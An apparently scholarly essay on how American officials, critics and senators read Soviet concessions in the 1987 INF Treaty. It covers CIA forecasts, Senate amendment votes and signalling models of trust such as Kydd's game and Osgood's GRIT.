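Gates explained at the table that he distrusted the improvement in relations because the détente of the 1970s had been a "false start". He said the two governments had begun it with too much optimism, then quarrelled over human rights, the Third World and strategic weapons until the good feeling was gone. He wanted any lasting relationship to rest on a realistic view of their differences. His case for reading the concessions as tactical therefore depended at least as much on the history of the 1970s as on anything Gorbachev had done in the INF talks.

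### The CIA's forecast on strategic weapons

In November the CIA's Soviet analysts also considered whether Moscow would drop the SDI condition for strategic weapons, as it had for INF, and thought it would not. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* predicted that Soviet negotiators might be flexible about wording for some months to get a framework agreement before Reagan left office. But before signing a treaty that committed them to reductions, they would insist on clearly defined limits on SDI and a right to withdraw if the United States exceeded them.

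The analysts argued first that the Soviet Union trailed in most of the technologies needed for a missile shield and that its industry would take at least ten years to catch up. Until then, its best protection was to keep enough missiles to overwhelm an American shield. Akhromeyev had told the New York Times in October that if each side came down to 6,000 warheads, the United States could in theory build an effective shield. The analysts also doubted that Gorbachev would risk being accused of endangering the country by cutting its main deterrent while SDI went ahead without limits. Boris Yeltsin, a strong supporter of Gorbachev, had just lost his post as head of the Moscow party, which strengthened the conservatives in the Politburo.

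Under the heading "Buying Time", they agreed with Gates that Gorbachev needed to restrain military spending to rebuild industry. But they did not predict what he would do with a stronger economy or infer his attitude to strategic weapons from his concession on INF. They were right not to draw that inference, because SDI threatened Soviet strategic missiles and not the SS-20.

The forecast proved partly right. A footnote recorded a dissenting view that opposition in Congress and among the public would weaken SDI so much that Moscow would not need defined limits. In September 1989 Moscow dropped its demand for an agreement on defences, and the two governments signed the strategic treaty in 1991 without one. However, the Soviet Union declared that it might withdraw from it if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty, which is close to the second condition the analysts had expected.

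For Washington in 1987, the paper implied that Reagan would probably have to accept some limit on SDI if he wanted a strategic treaty while he was still in office.

### What Washington did after each Soviet move

The table classifies the US government's next step after each of the main Soviet moves, as distinct from what American officials believed about those moves.

| Soviet move | What Washington did next | Kind of response |
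|---|---|---|
| June 1986: proposes cutting conventional forces in Europe by 25 per cent | Sent no reply, by Akhromeyev's account | Stood still |
| 28 February 1987: drops the SDI condition for INF | Presented a draft treaty on the Reykjavik terms, with a right to match shorter-range missiles | Accepted the gain and asked for more |
| 14 April: offers zero shorter-range missiles | Studied the offer through May, accepted it in June, and pressed for the last SS-20s in Asia | Accepted the gain and asked for more |
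| 22 July: offers the global double zero | Ruled out converting missiles or transferring them to allies | Reciprocated |
| 30 October: agrees to a summit without the strategic terms he had wanted | Announced the summit the same day | Accepted the gain |

Washington clearly reciprocated only in July, and it did so because Moscow had made that a condition. More typically, in his directives of May and June, Reagan put off and then accepted the offer on shorter-range missiles without giving Moscow anything outside INF.

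Reagan's government was preparing to do more on SDI. In the spring of 1987, after the delinking and before Shultz's trip to Moscow, the National Security Planning Group met to discuss how to test the system. The ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of space-based defences. Under the "narrow" interpretation, this ban covered lasers and other new technologies, while under the "broad" one the United States could test them but not deploy them. Weinberger complained that the narrow interpretation obliged him to plan tests in which the interceptor missed its target. Shultz asked, "What happens if we plan for a miss and we hit it?"

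The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* shows that the main dispute was with Congress, where senators were threatening to cut SDI's budget and forbid tests beyond the narrow interpretation. Shultz favoured a compromise with the senators. Weinberger would accept a short delay but opposed discussing with Moscow which tests to permit. Max Kampelman, who led the Geneva delegation, said he had discussed the subject with the Soviets without giving them "an inch". He feared that Congress would hand them something "they haven't paid for at the negotiating table". Reagan decided that the United States could move to the broad interpretation from January 1988. Nobody at the meeting mentioned INF or suggested that Gorbachev had earned anything by dropping the SDI condition for it a few weeks earlier.

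The planning group reviewed all the American arms control positions in September, when INF was nearly settled. According to a summary of the minutes in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War*, Reagan said he wanted a strategic treaty before he left office, but only a good one. Shultz declined to give his view "in a group like this" because it would leak. His caution is one reason the minutes of large meetings reveal so little about what he thought of Gorbachev.

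"Arms Control Decisions", a paper of 10 September from Carlucci's files in the Reagan Library's *The President* (2025), goes through the positions one by one. It calls the INF Treaty "a major accomplishment" and urges Reagan to settle the remaining issues quickly so that he can carry out the treaty while still in office. On defence in space, it advises him to "protect the promise of SDI at all costs" and to avoid any framework agreement that might restrict the programme before strategic reductions begin. Gorbachev asked Shultz for a framework agreement six weeks later.

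Under the paper's proposals for strategic weapons, the United States could raise its proposed limit on intercontinental missile warheads from 3,300 to 3,600 if Moscow showed flexibility. It should keep four other ceilings unchanged, including one of 4,800 on all ballistic missile warheads. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State* reports that when officials of the two countries met on 15 September, the Americans still called that ceiling essential and the Soviets still called it unnecessary.

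In the other negotiations, the paper recommended that Reagan hold his position on nuclear testing and conventional forces and harden it on chemical weapons. Some of his advisers opposed conventional reductions "even if larger for the Warsaw Pact than NATO", although unequal cuts in America's favour had been the main attraction of the INF terms. They feared that talks on conventional forces would draw in NATO's remaining short-range nuclear weapons, and they wanted to "string out" the discussions on procedure.

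An official who read the concessions as a sign of weakness would have acted this way, and one who read them as tactical would also have protected SDI. But the September paper bases its recommendations on verification, the allies, pressure from Congress and the president's conservative supporters, not on any theory of why Gorbachev was conceding. Reagan also wanted SDI for its own sake, so he might have refused to trade it even if he had trusted Gorbachev completely. The refusal to move on SDI therefore gave Soviet leaders little evidence of how Washington interpreted their concessions.

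### Did the treaty change anyone's mind?

Reagan's view of the Soviet Union changed more visibly than that of any other senior official. In March 1983 he called it an "evil empire". On 31 May 1988, in Moscow for his fourth summit with Gorbachev, he said the phrase belonged to "another time, another era". The Office of the Historian says he made the remark in Red Square.

The INF Treaty was only one of Reagan's reasons for saying so. His speechwriters' draft of a radio talk for 5 December 1987, in the same Reagan Library folder as the record of the KGB dinner, calls the treaty "a good bargain" but adds that "deep, fundamental differences" separated the two countries. In it, he complains that thousands of political and religious prisoners remained in Soviet jails, although Moscow had released some, and says that he would ask Gorbachev to set a date for leaving Afghanistan. By the time Reagan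 went to Moscow, Gorbachev had set one, and the first Soviet troops had left two weeks earlier. Reagan also gave much of the credit to Gorbachev personally, as a leader unlike his predecessors.

The treaty probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much. Reagan had been more willing than most of his officials to take Gorbachev seriously since early 1986, before Moscow made any of the main INF concessions, so the treaty confirmed a hope he already held.

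Reagan's bargaining position changed less than his language. In February 1988 he told the planning group that he wanted to make good use of his remaining months, but "I will not rush to an agreement for agreements' sake", according to minutes held by the CIA (1988). He had taken the same approach to a strategic treaty in September 1987, before he signed the INF Treaty.

The Pentagon's position on SDI may have softened slightly. The September paper would have left each side free to deploy defences from January 1995. After Carlucci replaced Weinberger as defence secretary, the National Security Council staff warned Powell before a summit that Carlucci might propose a promise not to deploy them until after 1996, according to a brief published by the Office of the Historian. Weinberger probably would not have suggested that. But the brief does not connect the idea with INF, and the most likely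 reason for the change is the new defence secretary.

Gates did not change his mind. On 16 June 1988, two weeks after the Moscow summit, he told an audience at the Naval War College that the Politburo had chosen Gorbachev because the Soviet Union was "in deep trouble". Its members hoped he could revive the country without changing the basic structure of the state or the party. The text is in a declassified CIA file misleadingly titled *Foreign National Marriage* (1988).

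The same file contains a letter Gates wrote on 14 July to Arnold Beichman, a columnist at the Washington Times. On 25 June Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, had admitted at a press conference in Moscow that the Soviet Union had opposed nuclear war but had still based its policy on the possibility of winning one. Beichman wrote that the admission vindicated the American hawks of the 1970s. Gates agreed, and quoted Ermarth's remark that it was nice for "those of us who were in the minority" to have such clear confirmation. He added that Beichman had made his life "a bit uncomfortable" by placing him in open opposition to the president.

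Zagladin's admission could also have counted in Gorbachev's favour, because Zagladin said the policy was over, and no earlier Soviet government would have let him describe it in public. In his letter, Gates treats the admission only as proof that he had been right about the past. This small example suggests how little the INF Treaty was likely to sway an official who already thought Soviet reform was a means of recovering strength.

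An April 1989 estimate, reproduced by RRCHNM, shows that the intelligence agencies were still divided sixteen months after the signing. They agreed that Gorbachev would probably stay in power and that his reforms were more likely than not to continue, but disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would become less competitive in the long run. Some analysts still considered the changes "largely tactical" and attributed them, as Gates had in 1987, to Moscow's need for a breathing space.

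## The public debate: senators, critics and opinion polls

People outside the government argued openly about why Moscow would accept such unequal terms, a question American officials seldom addressed on paper. Many critics saw the acceptance as a tactical move, and some considered the size of the Soviet cut itself a reason to suspect a trick.

### The critics' argument

Brent Scowcroft, Gerald Ford's former national security adviser, who had a reputation as a moderate on arms control, met reporters on 17 April 1987, the week Shultz visited Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scowcroft Voices Doubts on Soviet Arms Offer* (1987), he thought trading three Soviet warheads for each American one called for sharp scepticism "unless the Soviets have fundamentally changed and are now engaged in philanthropy". Richard Nixon made a similar argument in an interview with Time later that month,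 saying that Gorbachev was "not a philanthropist" and so must expect a gain that was not apparent from the numbers.

Nixon and Henry Kissinger explained what that gain might be in a joint newspaper column on 26 April, which the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Spurns Nixon, Kissinger View* summarised along with officials' replies. They argued that because the Warsaw Pact had larger conventional forces, a treaty that removed the American missiles but left the Soviet armies in place "would simply make Europe safe for conventional war". They feared the worst crisis in NATO's history, and Nixon believed that Gorbachev's real aim was to "decouple" the United States from Europe. A Soviet leader with entirely traditional aims might give up a great many missiles to achieve that separation.

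The argument only works if the missiles did something that other American nuclear weapons could not. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander until June 1987, tried to show this in The Christian Science Monitor's *Maintaining credible deterrence in Europe*. He argued that aircraft could threaten Soviet territory, but many would be lost to air defences, and NATO needed the same planes for conventional war. Even with refuelling, the F-111 bomber could reach only the westernmost Soviet military districts. Sea-launched cruise missiles were sometimes scarce and hard to coordinate. NATO could also use submarine-launched ballistic missiles, but Soviet commanders could not tell them from the start of an all-out American attack and might respond with an all-out attack of their own.

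Rogers also objected to eliminating the shorter-range missiles. This would leave NATO with 95 Lance launchers, which could fire about 115 kilometres, against more than 1,200 Soviet weapons with ranges of up to 300 kilometres. He wanted to convert the Pershing II into the Pershing IB, the option that Chervov and Glitman agreed to rule out two months later. Stars and Stripes (1987) reported that Rogers left his post bitterly and accused the administration of easing him out over policy disagreements.

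These critics had a serious point, since a Europe with fewer nuclear weapons suited the Warsaw Pact's larger armies, as the General Staff's own studies implied. But a friendly Soviet government could have made the same offer as a hostile one, so this advantage does not prove hostile intent. Scowcroft's argument from the numbers is weaker still. By his reasoning, an equal cut would have preserved a Soviet lead and an unequal one looked like bait, so no offer on missiles could have reassured him.

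Two of the critics, Nixon and Kissinger, said what would reassure them. They wanted the final American withdrawal to depend on an agreement ending Soviet conventional superiority, an approach that Scowcroft also thought ideal but predicted Moscow would never accept. They also wanted the last 100 Soviet warheads in Asia removed, and Gorbachev met this condition in July.

None of the three expected to stop the treaty or was set on stopping it. Scowcroft predicted in April that the Senate would approve it, and Nixon told Time that it could be a step towards a "comprehensive compromise". By October Kissinger had written an article about how to hold NATO together after the treaty. William Clark, a former national security adviser to Reagan, sent it to the president with a note calling it "compelling" (Clark, 1987). Kissinger later said that he would support ratification despite the treaty's shortcomings,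 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger Sees Shortcomings in Treaty*.

### The defenders' reply

Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered Nixon and Kissinger on the day their column appeared. He said the conventional imbalance had existed before the American missiles arrived in 1983 and would be the same after they left. The treaty would also remove the SS-20s that had made Europeans doubt the American guarantee, which made his answer better than it may seem.

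Adelman called the proposed link to conventional forces a "killer amendment". The two alliances had been discussing those forces for more than a decade with almost no result, so a missile treaty that had to wait for an agreement on them might never come. He thought only a European build-up could correct the imbalance. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a former Kissinger aide, agreed that negotiating on missiles and conventional forces together was probably impossible. He also thought Kissinger underrated the aircraft and cruise missiles that would remain.

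When Reagan submitted the treaty to the Senate in January 1988, he addressed the fear of decoupling. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) lists what would still protect Europe: the remaining American nuclear weapons, the British and French forces, and conventional forces that included more than 300,000 American troops. The troops were probably the best evidence of American commitment, since a Soviet invasion would kill many of them whatever missiles were based nearby.

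Rogers's successor, General John Galvin, told senators that he could still deter an attack and defend Europe under the treaty. Senators could not easily tell how far to trust either general. Galvin was a serving officer speaking for a treaty his president had signed. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that some NATO diplomats had linked Rogers's departure to his criticism of the zero option.

Other commentators accepted that Gorbachev wanted to weaken NATO but doubted that he was succeeding. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Gorbachev's European Gamble* described his concessions as a "down payment" on political gains he had yet to receive. France was quietly cooperating more closely with NATO, and the anti-nuclear left had failed to win that year's elections in West Germany and Britain. On this view, Washington could accept the missile cuts without first deciding whether Gorbachev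 was sincere, because his political strategy was not working.

*How Should America Respond to Gorbachev's Challenge?*, an EastWest Institute task force report from October 1987, comes closer to treating the Soviet acceptance of the zero option as sincere. It counts the acceptance among several Soviet moves towards positions the West had long held, and recommends an active response, including a rapid agreement on strategic weapons and expanded trade. The task force admitted that Soviet intentions remained unclear, but it did not share the fear of giving Moscow a breathing space. It argued that Soviet economic problems would take a long time to solve, and that greater openness could meanwhile moderate how Moscow used its power.

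### Conservatives against each other

Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman who was running for president, gave the conservative opposition its main arguments in a 1987 speech. In the Heritage Foundation's *INF Arms Control*, he granted that the deal then under discussion looked like "an offer too good to refuse". Each side would keep 100 warheads, and Moscow would give up more than six for every one the United States gave up. But he believed that Gorbachev had called NATO's bluff on the zero option and that, as a result, many people were questioning the American commitment to NATO.

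Kemp set four conditions for any treaty. The final terms met his demand for a global zero that included Soviet cruise missiles. He wanted limits on shorter-range missiles and a NATO guarantee to deploy its own where needed, but the second zero banned them for both sides. He also wanted inspection of suspect sites on demand, which the treaty did not provide. His fourth condition was that Moscow come down to the American level before the United States destroyed anything, and the negotiators had compromised on that. He added that even a treaty that met all four conditions might not be in the American interest, because the Senate would have to judge it in the light of Soviet behaviour.

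The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation in Washington, added to the case against Gorbachev in the week before the summit. Its paper *Back to the Future?* (1987) compares him to Nikita Khrushchev, who relaxed controls at home but suppressed the Hungarian uprising and sent missiles to Cuba. It calls Gorbachev's "new political thinking" a new tactic for pursuing traditional goals and warns the West against trying to help him.

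The Heritage paper is more useful than most criticism of the time because it lists what a real compromise would involve, including smaller Soviet conventional forces in Europe, withdrawal from Afghanistan and an end to the claim of permanent control over Eastern Europe. The list does not mention missiles. Within about two years Gorbachev had acted on all three points, so the paper's tests of compromise were reasonable even though its forecast was wrong.

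Some activists turned on Reagan himself. Howard Phillips, head of the Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, called him a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda, and opponents of the treaty ran newspaper advertisements comparing him to Neville Chamberlain. Others on the right thought Reagan had won. *America's Conservatives Mustn't Block the Fruits of Peace Through Strength*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the treaty could persuade both parties that military strength brought agreements, and that it would be irresponsible to waste the chance.

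Reagan gave the same account as the Senate debate opened in May 1988, recalling that American negotiators had held to their objectives while the Soviets walked out, came back and finally changed their position in 1987. Shultz had already replied to Nixon and Kissinger in Time that "we should collect our winnings". These men held a version of the weakness reading, since they credited the result to American firmness, but they used it to argue for signing and did not suggest holding out for a further Soviet concession.

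### The hearings

The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. In July 1987 Frank Carlucci, then national security adviser, warned the White House chief of staff, Howard Baker, not to assume that they would approve anything Reagan signed. His memorandum is in the Reagan Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*. Carlucci expected senators to "blow smoke" about conventional forces, because Congress would not pay for the weapons needed to correct the imbalance. He was more worried about verification, which was easier to understand than the technical details of missiles and appealed to Americans who distrusted Soviet intentions.

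The same file shows that even Richard Perle, the zero option's champion, was wavering. He had given the treaty a cautious welcome in March 1987, but in November he telephoned the White House to say he might not be able to support it. He thought the rush to meet deadlines was leading the Americans to give way on verification. Rhett Dawson, the aide who took the call, suspected that Perle mainly wanted to save the Pentagon nomination of an ally, Frank Gaffney, who resigned the next day.

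Three Senate committees held hearings from January 1988. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the treaty's leading opponent, gave Shultz a classified document that he said showed Washington had been misled about the number of Soviet missiles. The CIA's and the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimates of the SS-20 force differed by about 300 missiles, and Helms argued that Moscow could be hiding the difference. "I don't know whether they have 300 more missiles or not," Caspar Weinberger told him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty*. He also said there had been "a lot of Soviet cheating", but he supported the treaty, as did the other four former defence secretaries who appeared that day.

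Helms also complained that the treaty let Moscow keep the nuclear material from its warheads. Senators from both parties dismissed this complaint. The Los Angeles Times' *Senators Call Helms' INF Criticism a 'Red Herring'* reported that Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, compared reusing the old warheads to putting 1935 engines in 1988 Cadillacs. The comparison suits whole warheads better than the nuclear material inside them, which engineers could rework.

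Some people who disliked the treaty supported it anyway. Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, testified that it would leave Europe somewhat more vulnerable and NATO somewhat weaker. She still wanted the Senate to approve it, because rejection would make Europeans fear that the United States had become ungovernable. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's former defence secretary, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Defense Chief Brown Supports INF Treaty* that rejection would convince Moscow that Washington was not serious about arms control. Rogers urged senators to reject the treaty in a speech the same day, but acknowledged during the hearings that rejection could be disastrous for NATO.

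Such testimony left critics in a difficult position. Once Reagan had signed the treaty, a senator could accept every premise of Nixon and Kissinger's argument and still vote for it, because rejecting it might itself damage the alliance the two men wanted to protect.

The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 17 votes to 2 after 21 days of hearings. Helms opposed it, as did Larry Pressler of South Dakota, who wanted the president to certify first that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had equal conventional forces. A White House lobbyist recalled, in a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, that 20 to 25 senators had reservations when he began work and that he was told to reduce the opposition to ten.

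### The amendments and the final vote

The full Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586* (1988). Senators had already defeated a series of proposed changes and conditions, and those votes are a better guide to their doubts than the final tally. The table lists some of the main votes, counting a vote to table a proposal, which kills it, as a vote against.

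| Proposal and sponsor | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the treaty until a strategic arms treaty is ratified (Humphrey) | 5 | 81 | Voteview |
| Delay it until NATO has supplies for 15 days of conventional defence (Humphrey) | 8 | 73 | Voteview |
| Allow withdrawal if either side gives false information (Helms) | 9 | 89 | Voteview |
| Delay it until the president certifies Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty (Symms) | 11 | 85 | Voteview |
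| Delay it until the president certifies the Soviet figures for SS-20s (Helms) | 13 | 81 | Voteview |
| Ban new missile stages that resemble those of banned missiles (Wallop) | 26 | 68 | Voteview |
| Exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads (Hollings) | 28 | 69 | Los Angeles Times |
| Reject any interpretation that does not bind Moscow equally (Wilson) | 45 | 53 | Los Angeles Times |

Humphrey's proposal on conventional supplies, which came closest to what Nixon and Kissinger had asked for, won eight votes. Proposals based on distrust of Soviet declarations or past Soviet conduct did little better. Senators were more willing to support specific changes, such as Wallop's attempt to close the gap created by the similar stages of the SS-20 and SS-25. These votes probably understate the senators' doubts. Many who distrusted Moscow must have opposed the conditions because they would have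 delayed the treaty indefinitely or forced Reagan to renegotiate it.

Five senators voted against the treaty: the Republicans Helms, Gordon Humphrey, Steve Symms and Malcolm Wallop, and the Democrat Ernest Hollings. All five had sponsored proposals listed in the table. Pressler, who had opposed the treaty in committee, voted for it.

The most bitter dispute was over American law and SDI. Democrats thought Reagan's broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty ignored what the Senate had understood when it approved that treaty, and they wanted to stop any president from doing the same with the INF Treaty. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, proposed a condition binding the president to the interpretation he and the Senate had shared at the time of approval. It passed by 72 votes to 27, with 20 Republicans in favour. Byrd considered the condition more important than the treaty. Reagan doubted it was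 constitutional, and some Republicans called it a Senate power grab. Wilson's proposal, which Byrd thought would undo his condition, failed later the same day, and the large vote for it therefore reflected views on presidential power more than views on the Soviet Union.

The administration emphasised the unequal cuts in its case for the treaty. In a January 1988 statement, the White House promised "asymmetric reductions favoring the United States" (Reagan Library, 1988). Carlucci, by then defence secretary, suggested at the hearings that the principle could serve in later negotiations, according to Time's *INF Faces a Final Hurdle*. It is less clear how many senators voted for the treaty because the cuts were unequal. In remarks quoted after the vote in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*, Byrd credited NATO's steadfastness and bipartisan cooperation, and the Republican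 leader, Bob Dole, called it "America's treaty". Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, played down the reductions as only 4 per cent of the superpowers' warheads and valued the treaty as a foundation for larger cuts.

At least one senator doubted that Moscow would apply the principle of unequal cuts to its armies. In the Congressional Record (1988) for 11 May, he quotes Gorbachev's promise in Prague a year earlier that the side with more forces would cut them to create a balance. He responds with a sarcastic "Hooray" and asks what the Warsaw Pact had done since. Gorbachev had not yet made any such cut.

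### Trust, inspection and public opinion

National polls from the months around the Washington summit generally showed large majorities for the treaty, but also widespread doubt that the Soviet Union would keep its agreements. Many Americans must therefore have supported the treaty without trusting Moscow. The separate totals do not show whether they relied on inspection, liked the unequal cuts or simply trusted Reagan. To find out, a pollster would have had to ask the same respondents about all three reasons and compare the answers of supporters and opponents.

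In a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Nixon, Kissinger View on Arms*, Harold Waterhouse asked how giving up 316 warheads in return for 1,064 could be a bad deal. Scowcroft had treated much the same numbers as a warning, but Waterhouse's letter shows how someone could support the deal without considering Soviet motives.

Senators left a fuller record of their reasons. Few of the treaty's best-known supporters claimed to trust Moscow, and they valued inspection highly but did not think it foolproof. In a July 1987 memorandum attached to Carlucci's, Weinberger had argued that if the two countries trusted each other enough for inspection to work, they would probably not need a treaty. Adelman had testified that the United States could have only 30 to 40 per cent confidence in verification. Even the Foreign Relations Committee, which strongly backed the treaty, concluded only that fears of undetected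 Soviet violations were "probably" unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*.

A senator who shared these doubts could still prefer the treaty. If Moscow was hiding 300 SS-20s, rejecting the treaty would let it keep both those and the 650 or so it had declared. The United States would also keep its missiles in Europe, but the allies had already agreed to their removal, and keeping them there might have been hard after the Senate rejected the treaty.

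## Signalling models: when a concession shows good intentions

Scowcroft and Waterhouse could have learned about Soviet intentions from the unequal cuts only by comparing how likely a hostile Soviet government and a friendly one were to make that offer. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a formal model on this comparison in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

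### Kydd's model

The model has two states, each of which may be trustworthy or hostile. A trustworthy state would rather return the other's cooperation than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to the other being trustworthy. Both states choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. After seeing each other's choice, they choose again on a second issue, which may be more or less important than the first.

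Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the two types with these payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | If it is trustworthy | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Both types lose equally when exploited, but only a hostile state does better by exploiting the other side than by cooperating with it, so only a hostile state gives something up when it cooperates. Kydd derives his central result from this difference. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than hostile ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

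If the two states had only one choice to make, these payoffs imply that a trustworthy state should cooperate only if it thought the other at least 50 per cent likely to be trustworthy. Below that level, two trustworthy states would compete out of fear of each other. With two choices, they can avoid this by using the first to show that they are trustworthy. The stakes of that first choice must be high enough that a hostile state will not pass up the chance to exploit the other, but low enough that a trustworthy state will risk cooperating. Trustworthy states then cooperate and hostile ones defect, so each learns what the other is, which game theorists call a separating equilibrium.

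The right size for the first step depends on how much the two states trust each other. If each starts with 30 per cent trust in the other, the payoffs in the table require a first issue between 0.6 and 1.5 times as important as the second. At 10 per cent trust, the limits are 0.2 and 0.25. Some suitable first step always exists, which is why Kydd could write that trustworthy states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range narrows quickly as trust falls, so two very suspicious governments would have to judge the size of the first step more precisely than diplomacy usually allows.

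If the importance of the first issue is below the lower limit, a hostile state may cooperate on it so that the other side will trust it on the bigger one. This is the tactical reading in the model's terms. Where trust is already fairly high and the first issue is minor, every hostile state will do this, so the other side learns nothing from cooperation on that issue.

Kydd applies the model to the end of the Cold War in his book, where he calls the INF Treaty the "first important costly signal" that Soviet aims had changed. He argues that Gorbachev's later, larger steps to disengage from Europe eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers, because an expansionist leader would not have taken them. The American records fit this sequence. Gates, for example, had not changed his mind six months after the treaty was signed, when most of those steps were still to come.

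That fit supports the model only modestly, because the model allows so many outcomes that some version of it will match almost any history. In one outcome, both states defect twice whatever their types, because neither expects the other to cooperate. Kydd sets this outcome aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better. The model is more useful for working out what officials should have concluded than for showing how they actually reasoned.

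### How much a cut should change an observer's mind

Few real concessions fully distinguish trustworthy governments from hostile ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a concession should change the estimated probability that a government is trustworthy. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Moscow is trustworthy. A trustworthy Moscow would make a particular cut with probability 0.9, and a hostile Moscow would make it with probability 0.3. Out of 100 possible Soviet governments, 30 are trustworthy, and 27 of those make the cut. The other 70 are hostile, and 21 of those make it. Once Washington sees the cut, it knows it is dealing with one of these 48 governments, 27 of which are trustworthy. Its trust should rise to about 56 per cent, which is enough for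 cooperation under the payoffs in the table.

Suppose instead that economic strain would make a hostile Moscow cut with probability 0.8. The number of hostile governments making the cut rises from 21 to 56, and Washington's trust should rise only to 27 out of 83, or about 33 per cent. This is the weakness reading expressed in numbers. A sincere Soviet leader who would have made the cut anyway gains almost no trust by making it, because a hostile leader in his position would probably have done the same. Washington would misjudge him even though its reasoning was sound.

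However, the arithmetic supports only half of the view that the Soviets conceded out of weakness. It shows why Washington should learn little from the concession, but it does not show that more pressure would produce another one.

An official who thought it as likely as not that the Soviet economy was under strain should put the probability that Gorbachev was sincere at about 41 per cent. The condition of the economy affected how much an observer should learn from his concessions, though it could not show whether he was sincere.

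Gorbachev made several concessions, and a series should count for more than one. Without economic strain, a second concession with the same probabilities would raise Washington's trust from 56 to 79 per cent. Under economic strain, it would take eight concessions to raise that trust above 50 per cent. Even this assumes that each concession is independent evidence. If a single economic crisis lay behind all of them, a hostile government that had made the first would probably make the rest, and the eighth would add very little to the evidence.

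### Which Soviet steps were informative

The unequal missile numbers were poor evidence by this test. A hostile Soviet government had good reason to accept them, since the treaty removed the Pershing II and other Soviet weapons could hit most of the SS-20's targets. If Nixon and Kissinger were right that fewer nuclear weapons would favour the Soviet armies, a hostile government might have wanted the deal more than a trustworthy one. If a hostile government would have accepted with probability 0.9 and a trustworthy one with probability 0.6, a Soviet acceptance should have lowered Washington's estimate of the chance that Moscow was trustworthy from 30 to 22 per cent. Scowcroft's suspicion of a generous offer was therefore coherent, but it depended on how much a hostile Soviet government would have valued its advantage in conventional forces.

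As the missile numbers illustrate, a concession that leaves a government's security intact may prove little about its intentions. Some scholars have made this objection to all of Gorbachev's concessions, arguing that the huge Soviet nuclear arsenal gave him a "margin of safety". Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification*, reply that no objective measure of safety exists. Leaders judge for themselves how much vulnerability they can accept, and many in the Soviet military thought the concessions made the country less safe. The chapter treats delinking, on-site inspection and the global double zero as risks that Gorbachev took because he had come to trust Reagan.

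This explains well what Gorbachev believed about Reagan, but is less helpful about what Reagan should have believed about Gorbachev. The generals' objections could reassure Washington only if Washington knew about them, and much of the argument took place in private. Visible opposition would have been better evidence of Gorbachev's good intentions, since a leader who only wanted to mislead Washington had less reason to risk his position at home.

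Delinking exposed Gorbachev to political danger. Wheeler and colleagues point out that Reagan's political troubles might have kept him from delivering a strategic agreement even if he wanted one, which would have left Gorbachev with little to show his hardliners. But to Washington, delinking seemed to risk little, because Moscow had done it before and changed its mind, and could restore the SDI condition at any time with another statement. The step became better evidence of good intentions only as the months passed without a reversal.

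The Oka raises a different problem for Kydd's model, which assumes that both sides know how much the conceding side is giving up. The two sides disagreed about the missile's range, so giving it up could be strong evidence of goodwill to a Soviet officer and almost none to an American, even if both reasoned perfectly.

Inspection was the most informative of the four steps, because a government that meant to hide missiles had much more to lose from it than one that meant to comply. When Gorbachev accepted inspection of military exercises for the Stockholm Document in 1986, the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB all opposed him. Marshal Akhromeyev repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, of "state treason" in front of the Politburo. Accepting inspection was good evidence that Moscow would comply with the INF Treaty, but weaker evidence about its wider aims, because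 a hostile government could have planned to keep the treaty and threaten Europe with other weapons.

Inspection also reduced how much trust Washington needed. In the table, a state that cooperates with a cheat loses 1. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to cut that loss to 0.25, a trustworthy state should cooperate at 20 per cent trust instead of 50. If Washington started at 30 per cent, it could then sign without learning anything from Soviet concessions. Many senators seem to have been in roughly this position, so the 93–5 vote is weak evidence that the concessions had reassured them.

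### Osgood's small steps and Jervis's indices

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way of building trust four decades before Kydd's article. According to a news report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, in October 1961 that the arms race itself offered some hope because it had geared each power to respond to the other's moves. If an increase on one side produced an increase on the other, restraint might spread in the same way.

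Osgood called his plan Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. One side would take a series of conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement, and would take larger risks only as the other side responded. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. It adds that President Kennedy knew Osgood's work when he made his overture to Moscow in 1963.

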